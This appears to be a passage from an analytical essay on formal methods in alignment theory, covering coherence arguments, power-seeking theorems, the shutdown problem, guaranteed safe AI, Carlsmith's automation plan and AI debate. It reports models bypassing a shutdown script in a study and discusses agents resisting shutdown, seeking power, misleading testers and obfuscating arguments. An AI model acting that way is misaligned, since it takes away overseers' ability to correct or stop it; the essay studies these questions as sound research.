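Someone who formalizes an argument has to choose a logic, and the choice may already favour one side. The last step of Gödel's argument needs the rule that whatever is possibly necessary is true. This rule holds if, whenever one world is possible from a second, the second is also possible from the first.

Without this assumption, Nitpick found a counterexample with two worlds, in which a God-like being exists only in the first. The first world is possible from the second, but not the reverse. So in the second world it is possible that a God-like being exists necessarily, even though none exists there. Benzmüller and Scott call the assumption rather uncontroversial, but an atheist who grants that God is possible has good reason to examine it closely.

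Software makes it easier to reply to this objection because researchers can run the same argument in several logics. Another disputed choice is whether "something" covers only what exists in a given world or everything that could exist. Benzmüller and Scott tried both readings and a mixture that Anderson had recommended. The conclusion of Scott's version followed each time, and the contradiction in Gödel's manuscript did not depend on this choice either. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had already found that the argument needs only a logic weaker than S5, a standard logic of necessity.

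These comparisons can remove an objection or show exactly which assumption it concerns, but they cannot determine which logic is correct. Some philosophers blame modal collapse on the assumption that every condition defines a property, but Benzmüller and Scott leave logics without that assumption for future work. In their 2013 paper, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote that critical discussion of the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

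### Language models as translators

Experts put a lot of work into writing the encodings in all three cases. Language models could greatly reduce this work, but someone still has to choose the logic. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of AI in mathematics, observes that current autoformalization systems work within a fixed framework and cannot assess whether it is the right one. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) instead treats the logic as a setting that researchers can change when they check a model's reasoning.

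Other projects formalize moral reasoning. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates language models' answers to ethical dilemmas into modal logic to look for conflicts. In a dilemma about honesty towards a mother with late-stage dementia, one answer was that the choice is "not a straightforward violation of the duty to tell the truth". Another was that the case is morally complex because honesty, compassion and vulnerable people's rights are all at stake. The translation reduces the whole second answer to the single letter Q. A program can check whether Q conflicts with other formulas, but it can't examine what the answer says about honesty or compassion. Vague answers like these may also be consistent only because they commit the model to so little.

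In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the model Gemma-4 31B extracts moral dilemmas from texts and writes the competing duties as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all be satisfied at once. The paper mainly concludes that language models become decisive but easily swayed when they reward themselves for moral argument.

A translation can settle a question before the checker runs. Gemma, for example, is instructed to make the two duties mutually exclusive when possible, such as by writing one as X and the other as "not X". Z3 will then report the conflict that Gemma was instructed to create. Suppose a daughter could change the subject instead of lying to her mother or distressing her. If Gemma encodes the duties as "tell her" and "do not tell her", changing the subject counts as a breach of the first duty, and Z3 reports a conflict even though the daughter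 could have respected both.

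## Theorems in alignment theory and disputes over what they show

Alignment theorists have proved theorems about idealized agents, and people often cite these theorems in arguments about real AI systems. Such an argument has three parts. The proof shows that a conclusion follows from some assumptions. The definitions fix what words such as "power" mean in the theorem. The bridge principle is the claim that the defined terms describe something real, such as a trained neural network. In three prominent cases, people have rarely disputed the proofs but have argued for years about the definitions and the bridge principles.

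### Coherence arguments and the money pump

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by how likely each option makes the outcomes, and picks the option with the highest total. Many alignment theorists have expected advanced AI systems to behave this way because of a coherence argument:

1. Theorems show that any agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximizer will, in some situations, pursue a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
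2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

People who use the argument usually add that such agents are likely to acquire resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, denied the first premise. Thornley examined the theorems cited for it and found that none states it. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization exactly when they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class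 theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is not a trivial condition, because an agent that has to choose between two options can lack a preference without being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make it prefer that pot. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

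The usual argument against such gaps is a money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

1. The agent starts with A, and someone offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers to swap B for A−. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.
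3. The agent now has A−, although it could have kept A, which it prefers.

The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it has turned down A, so it refuses to swap B for A−, which is worse than A. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to take C. Taking C would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that could foresee being left with two options worse than A would have kept A.

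John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better. This also avoids the loss, but it can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the agent could swap A for B, which is not strictly better, and then swap B for something better than A. It would refuse the first swap, which Thornley's rule allows.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). One of his premises is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds B, it no longer matters that it used to hold A, so swapping B for A− cannot be irrational. But swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must include at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be the mistake. He concludes that the agent is required to keep A whenever the alternative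 is a later choice between A− and B, and he uses this requirement to construct a money pump in which incomplete preferences force the agent into a loss.

Thornley's rule conflicts with the premise about what the agent can still reach, because the agent takes account of an option it can no longer have. The premise is attractive for much the same reason as ignoring sunk costs. But Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas coherence arguments are used to predict what advanced systems will do, and a programmer could easily write an agent that remembers what it has turned down. Thornley is therefore right that the cited theorems do not rule out advanced agents with incomplete preferences, though this leaves open whether training tends to produce them.

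Many of the first replies to Thornley's post were about the title. One commenter called it plainly wrong and compared it to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. The commenter used "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property. Thornley answered that the first premise is false under either definition.

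The commenter then objected that hardly anyone believes the strong claim that every advanced AI must maximize expected utility, since a very powerful system might violate an axiom in one trivial situation that never arises. Thornley apologized for being unclear and explained that the post was meant to deny a weaker claim, that every agent that violates the axioms would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. This cleared up the misunderstanding, but neither side changed its mind about whether completeness is a reasonable assumption, and Thornley later gave essentially the same argument in another discussion. By Thornley's account, the AI safety community had been discussing coherence arguments for about fifteen years before the post, and the mistake about the theorems had gone uncorrected for more than ten.

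Even if advanced systems did satisfy all the axioms, that might not help much in predicting their behaviour. Rohin Shah made this objection in a post collected on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, then any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. To predict that a system will acquire resources, one also has to assume that its utility function is defined over a narrower class of outcomes, such as how many coins it has. Katja Grace replied in another post that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

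### Optimal policies and power

Many alignment theorists expect AI systems with very different goals to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

The agent in the theorems moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy determines which action the agent takes in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is then:

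POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent cannot change. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor at the front converts the total into an amount per step.

For example, suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that people have shut down stays in one state forever. If that state's reward is r, the agent's total discounted reward is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will settle in the better one, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so this agent has more power.

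The theorems also need a definition of "most". Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and being in the kitchen or the garden does in the other four. In this sense, most reward functions favour staying on.

One of the main theorems generalizes this. Suppose that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another, and that the agent can reach the states in those futures only through these actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. The proof pairs each rearrangement that favours the second action with one that favours the first, by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

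Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a state it can never leave, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions look nothing like the game's real score, but if the agent maximizes its average reward per step, most of them still make it optimal to stay alive.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments where agents can observe everything relevant. They also acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random, and that nobody had yet formally worked out when seeking POWER means taking power away from others. They still expected the main conclusions to generalize, and conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

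The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but argues that they do not support this conjecture. One objection is that POWER is defined as the ability to achieve goals, and seeking that ability need not harm anyone. An agent that wants to save whales, for example, also benefits from being able to achieve its goals.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the example with the kitchen and the garden, the highest reward is there in ten out of every twelve arrangements, so most reward functions favour going there. If this is a good prediction about real agents, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would instead treat the ten states as much the same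 as being off, then counting states does not predict their behaviour, and the original argument fails too.

This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, because the modeller chooses how many states represent "off". Thorstad adds that we cannot tell from the number of bad options someone has how likely they are to choose one. A person who meets an old lady on the street could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values they attach to these outcomes favour a crime, but most people would not commit one.

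Thorstad's reasons for optimism about real systems are less convincing. One is that GPT-4o, asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer, wrote that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. This shows that the model could identify an unacceptable plan, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do.

Turner and Tadepalli later tried to make the theorems more realistic in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. They assumed instead that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. This covers many more kinds of agent, but someone still has to show that real training meets this assumption and that the parameters people choose are typical of the ones the theorem counts.

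By 2024 Turner had rejected this use of both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner admits to being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and to having misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. Turner's main reason is that reward has a different role in training than in the theorems. During training, reward affects how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network after each action. The resulting network need not try to get reward, so a policy that maximizes reward may be a poor model of it.

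Turner also quotes an argument that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made against a different claim, that training will probably produce systems that secretly scheme against people. Almost all functions that fit a network's training data perfectly give wrong answers on new data. A network trained on some four-digit sums can still learn to do others, although counting functions would lead us to expect that it could not. The result depends on which functions training tends to find, and a simple count leaves this out.

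Another researcher had made a similar criticism earlier in a forum discussion, arguing that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study because an optimal policy for the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner defended them as a useful simplification, like treating a cow as a sphere in physics, but later added a note conceding that the critic had been right. Turner did not withdraw the theorems and still found them interesting, but had changed position on what they implied for trained networks.

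Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect the theorems to training. In their model, as Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent learns some reward function that gives the right behaviour in every situation it met during training. In new situations, all the reward functions that fit the training are equally likely. If one of them favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the rewards of the "off" state and a state the agent can keep returning to produces another that fits equally well. This second function favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. When there are many states the agent can keep returning to, most of the reward functions that fit favour staying on.

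The theorem depends on treating all these reward functions as equally likely. Thorstad objects that a model which has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. This seems right for familiar cases, since models do generalize. How well they would generalize to a request to shut down during a catastrophe is an empirical question that the theorem does not help answer.

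### The shutdown problem

Another group of results concerns how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function that would make an agent:

- shut down when someone presses a button;
- not try to prevent people from pressing it;
- not try to get them to press it;
- make sure that any new systems it builds also shut down on command;
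- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

One approach is to compensate the agent for shutting down. Suppose a factory robot expects 100 units of utility if it keeps working and none if people switch it off. It would give up one unit to disable its off button. If its designers add a bonus of 100 units for being off, it expects 100 either way and has no reason to interfere with the button. But it also has no reason to give up one unit to repair a broken button, so people could lose the ability to switch it off. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all the conditions, and called the problem "wide-open", but they did not prove that the conditions are incompatible.

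In 2024 Thornley proved a theorem that makes the difficulty more precise. It concerns an agent that can prevent people from pressing the button, leave the button alone, or cause someone to press it. Thorstad lists six assumptions:

1. Whether the agent prefers one option to another does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
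4. It does not mind if probability shifts between results it is indifferent between.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices.
6. It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects from staying on to the one it expects from being shut down, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get them to press it.

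The proof is short. Suppose the chance of someone pressing the button is 10 percent if the agent tries to prevent it, 50 percent if the agent does nothing and 90 percent if the agent encourages it. Preventing it gives the agent a 90 percent chance of the result it prefers, compared with 50 percent for doing nothing. By the third assumption, the agent prefers the higher chance. By the sixth, it has no objection to interfering with the button, so it interferes.

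The agent can leave the button alone only if it has no preference between being on and being off. Indifference would not be robust, because an agent indifferent between ten coins with a short life and ten coins with a long one will prefer the long life if it comes with an eleventh coin. A preferential gap can remain when the extra coin is added. Thornley therefore proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such agents violate completeness, so the proposal depends partly on Thornley being right about coherence arguments. If advanced agents tend to develop complete preferences, they will not keep the gaps that are supposed to make them safe.

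Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way. Thorstad describes the environment as a grid where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between shorter and longer games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the one they chose.

Thorstad thinks this kind of safety could greatly reduce an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, whereas an ordinary agent would collect 100. Yet Cullen and colleagues give both agents a perfect score for usefulness, because their measure compares each result only with the best possible result for a game of that length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "useful". A proof cannot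 settle how much performance people should give up for this kind of safety.

Other philosophers question whether these are the right conditions. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), reject the condition that an agent must not seek its own shutdown. They propose building agents whose goal is to be off. If such an agent became capable enough to escape human control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by threatening them. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it seems.

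Thorstad also drops this condition and limits the problem to cases in which the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and people have asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem is about what an agent prefers when nobody has asked for anything. A request to stop is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, which matters to an agent that wants to avoid harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to interfering with the button after such a request, and would then violate the sixth assumption.

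Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this dislike only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore an urgent request and cause a catastrophe. He is right that the theorem does not establish that the agent would be willing to do this. But his answer assumes that the agent has learned to care about harm or about people's wishes, and that this concern will be strong enough when it matters. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this will be true of real systems. The theorem helps locate the disagreement, because each side can say which assumption it expects a real system to violate.

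*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent can meet conditions much like those of Soares and colleagues. This result is compatible with Thornley's, though the two appear to conflict, because the theorems assume different things about the agent. The paper gives the agent separate values for safety and for its task. In a simple game with one decision about an off switch, the agent meets the conditions exactly. Over many decisions, the chance that it violates a condition stays below a limit that depends on how accurately it has learned each value and how well it plans. The paper calls this a testable design principle for language models. Anyone applying the principle would still have to show that a model's errors stay small in situations it has never met, which the theorem assumes.

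Experiments can test some of the bridge principles. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, bypassed the script between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

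A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing harmful was at stake and clearer instructions mostly removed the behaviour. But the results show that resistance can depend heavily on how people word a request. Thornley's theorem does not represent requests, so it could not have predicted this dependence.

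### What a proof assistant could check

Researchers seem to have written little alignment theory in Lean. One example is *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which contains a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It also defines alignment as a formal relation between an agent's preferences and human values, and claims that this provides machine-checked guarantees. But Lean cannot establish that a language model has preferences of the kind defined, or that any object in the code represents what people value.

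Machine checking could still have prevented at least one mistake. In a 2007 paper, Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected-utility maximization just from the assumption that an agent has no exploitable weaknesses. Thornley traces the claim about coherence theorems to this paper and points out that the derivation overlooks completeness. A proof assistant would not have accepted the derivation until someone stated completeness as a hypothesis or proved it. Readers would then have seen that the theorem needed an assumption the coherence argument left out.

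Theorems like these have some of the features that make checking easy. Their terms have fixed meanings within the theorem, readers can check the steps one at a time, and the mathematical assumptions are explicit. But their statements are usually not much shorter than their proofs. Thornley's result takes a few lines to derive once the six assumptions are in place, and most of the work is in understanding and judging those assumptions. A proof-checking kernel would save little time for readers of Turner's paper, who, one critic complained, had to absorb about twenty definitions, each building on others, before they could tell what the theorems meant.

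A commenter in a forum discussion about evaluating alignment proposals argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and that formalization does little to fix this. Formalizing an argument is difficult, the commenter said, and people must still rely on an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones they care about.

The best reply in that discussion was that people can recognize a good formal definition, or a good objection to one, more easily than they can come up with it. They will make mistakes, but some people or AI systems can propose definitions while others look for faults. The first commenter responded that learning to recognize a good answer is most of the work, and gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers had spent far more effort learning which attacks to worry about than designing AES, and they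 still could not prove it secure.

The history of these theorems partly supports both commenters. Dreamland takes a paragraph to explain, and readers can see the difficulty without being able to prove the theorem it concerns. Turner, who had more reason than most to defend the power-seeking papers, eventually accepted that they did not apply to trained networks. But the time this took counts against the optimistic view. Thornley only needed to read what the cited theorems state, which anyone could have done at any time in the previous decade.

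## Ways to make alignment claims easier to check

Researchers have proposed several ways to let a machine or an outsider check alignment claims. Some would state the requirements for a safe system in a formal language. Others would look for experiments that bear on conceptual questions, have AI systems argue before a judge, or build a shared library of definitions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of approaches with three parts:

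- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The argument for safety guarantees is that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

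The verifier works like a proof assistant. People would not have to understand its proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm them. The other two parts, the world model and the specification, are harder. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom, a model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still. The top grade for specifications goes to one that encodes everything people might want in every context.

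An imperfect world model can still support a guarantee if people know how often it is wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

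Some specifications are fairly easy to write. For a self-driving car, engineers can rank a set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. But to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use something measurable in its place, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

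### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case. One of its examples is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed but no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

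*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, answers both critics. A world model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof based on it holds whatever the exact temperature is. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

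Both sides discuss machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a narrower test of whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but a virus that passed could not infect people. The test may still be too hard to carry out, but it shows how a conservative model can avoid the need for a complete one. It also shows how much depends on the specification, since a virus that destroys wheat could pass with a correct proof that it cannot infect people.

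*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the Guaranteed Safe AI approach to subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not recommend the approach for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach also does not try to shape an AI system's goals. These limits make the proposal more credible, but they exclude most of the claims that alignment theorists argue about.

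Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, like stating completeness as a hypothesis in a coherence theorem. Their other argument is that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a system might have an accurate model that people could not read or audit.

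### What researchers have built since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The agency originally hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their outputs.

ARIA changed course in late 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that there was little point in training specialised ones. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million moved from training specialised models to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA dropped a planned second round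 of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because its requirements are relatively easy to state. An earlier American programme showed that verified components, including the seL4 system, could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, critical software could become much safer. But success with software would be only weak evidence that anyone can specify harmlessness.

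Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust in the results will depend mainly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore also working on tools that look for hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

The evidence so far suggests that this will be difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning, so proofs based on them may give false assurance. The survey also describes a study in which agents that carry out transactions did not reliably complete tasks safely, even when most individually unsafe actions were blocked.

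World models are not much further along. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal and notes that sound simplifications of physical laws are still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they act, while building a symbolic version that a program can analyse. This could save a lot of work, but someone would still have to decide whether a symbol labelled "safe" covers the right situations.

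### Checking the question and leaving the answer to a machine

In the Stanford essay *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends formal methods as a general way for people to oversee AI research. A person cannot keep up with a language model by reading everything it writes, but if the argument is in Lean, they need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda accepts that these still require careful reading, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

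People checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading two lines of Lean instead of tens of thousands of pages. The saving is much smaller in alignment theory, because proofs such as Thornley's are short and most of the work is in judging their assumptions.

Miranda goes further and suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically. This may be true, but the difficulty would remain, because philosophers can already define exactly what makes one population better than another in several ways, and they disagree about which definition to use. Miranda seems to recognize this, because Miranda leaves people to choose the question and doubts that they can delegate knowing what they want.

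### Carlsmith's two-step plan

Carlsmith proposes first automating the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research. He compares this to building an AI system that can do physics, which might not require its builders to do much physics.

Much of the second step would involve finding out which evaluation methods people can trust. People can judge research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. For instance, a reader might check the claims in a physics textbook or look into its authors' reputations. Carlsmith suggests experiments on both methods.

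To test how well people can judge the research itself, experimenters could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, working with the model, arrive at the same results. For philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure whether AI helps those readers find the mistakes. For forecasting, they could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to predict later events.

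To test how well people can judge the process, experimenters could train a model on easy physics problems and see how it does on harder ones that they can still grade. The results would be evidence about problems too hard for them to grade. Carlsmith notes that this test fails if the model is deliberately misleading its testers. A commenter on the essay thought it could also fail with an honest model, which might learn to produce work that looks good to people. Work that looks good would be good on the easier problems, but not on the hardest ones. Experimenters can look for this by having novices grade work that experts can check, but in conceptual research there may be no experts whose verdict everyone accepts.

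### What a checker cannot see is missing

John Wentworth, who had earlier disputed the claim that verification is generally easier than generation, argued in the comments that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. Wentworth had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. Wentworth thought one figure rested on an unstated, false assumption about what the experiment measured.

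Carlsmith replied that although someone has to think of this explanation, others could then test it, for example by checking whether the chemical leaves the gap between cells before the cells reabsorb it. The explanation therefore falls outside conceptual research as he defines it.

Wentworth asked how anyone could verify that a paper is not missing a key concept. If an AI system names a missing concept, a reader can usually check whether the system is right, but if it answers that the paper looks good, the reader has nothing to check. Wentworth reported that language models already approve ideas that contain a basic confusion.

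Another commenter suggested requiring only that the system mention the important considerations it knows about, or that it not miss many more than human researchers do. Strong training might achieve this. Wentworth replied that "hope" is a good general term for plans that rely on an assumption nobody can verify.

Carlsmith's main reply was that developers face the same problem elsewhere. If they ask a model for a better neural network design, they also can't tell what good ideas it left out. He was looking for reasons why alignment research would be harder to automate than other research, and he didn't count general doubts about training as one. Wentworth roughly agreed, but added that if current methods fail for all sophisticated research, the methods that replace them may bring other surprises. Carlsmith thought this was a fair point.

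The comparison with network design does not fully answer the objection. A developer who misses a better design still has one that works and can measure how well, but someone who misses a gap in a safety argument may wrongly believe the system is safe. It would help if experimenters planted mistakes and measured how often a checker misses them, though they can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of.

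Past oversights could provide some less artificial tests. For more than ten years, alignment researchers overlooked the role of completeness in coherence arguments. Developers could train a model only on text from before Thornley's post and ask it what those arguments were missing. A model that found the gap would deserve more trust, though there may be few such cases where researchers now accept an answer.

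Other commenters doubted Carlsmith's partial hope that commercial pressure would solve the evaluation problem. One imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising a reward if it turned this into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year for any fraud to come to light before paying, and could judge success by the money without much skill in evaluating the system's work. Carlsmith's essay argued that such slow feedback makes training difficult, but the commenter pointed out that people reached the Moon without having practised on similar projects. If the commenter is right, companies could automate much of the economy without learning to evaluate research that has no such outcome.

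Another commenter argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment, because revenue eventually shows whether a more capable system works. Carlsmith mostly agreed and replied that restraint in developing AI is extremely important even if his plan succeeds.

### Debate between AI systems

A judge who hears two opponents argue can sometimes settle a question that is too large to check directly. Suppose a program with limited memory runs for about a million steps, and Alice claims it ends by printing "yes". The judge has time to check only one step.

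1. Alice writes down what the memory contains halfway through the run.
2. If her claim is false, at least one half of her account is false. Either the program never reaches the state she wrote down, or it does not go from there to "yes". Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice writes down the memory halfway through that half, and Bob picks again.
4. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

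If Alice's original claim is false, Bob can always pick a false half, so the last step will be wrong. If the claim is true and she reports the memory honestly, both halves are true every time and Bob cannot win.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input's length and no limit on time. The computation may take exponentially many steps, but repeatedly halving it keeps the number of rounds manageable. PSPACE includes everything in NP, where the judge reads a single certificate, and most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger.

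*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how debate between AI systems might work for a large software change. One system writes the change and another reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the writer defends the function by tracing the calculation. The reviewer then challenges a step that uses a shared software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

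### Arguments that hide their flaws

Perfect play is a strong assumption, because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that an honest opponent cannot tell which piece is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

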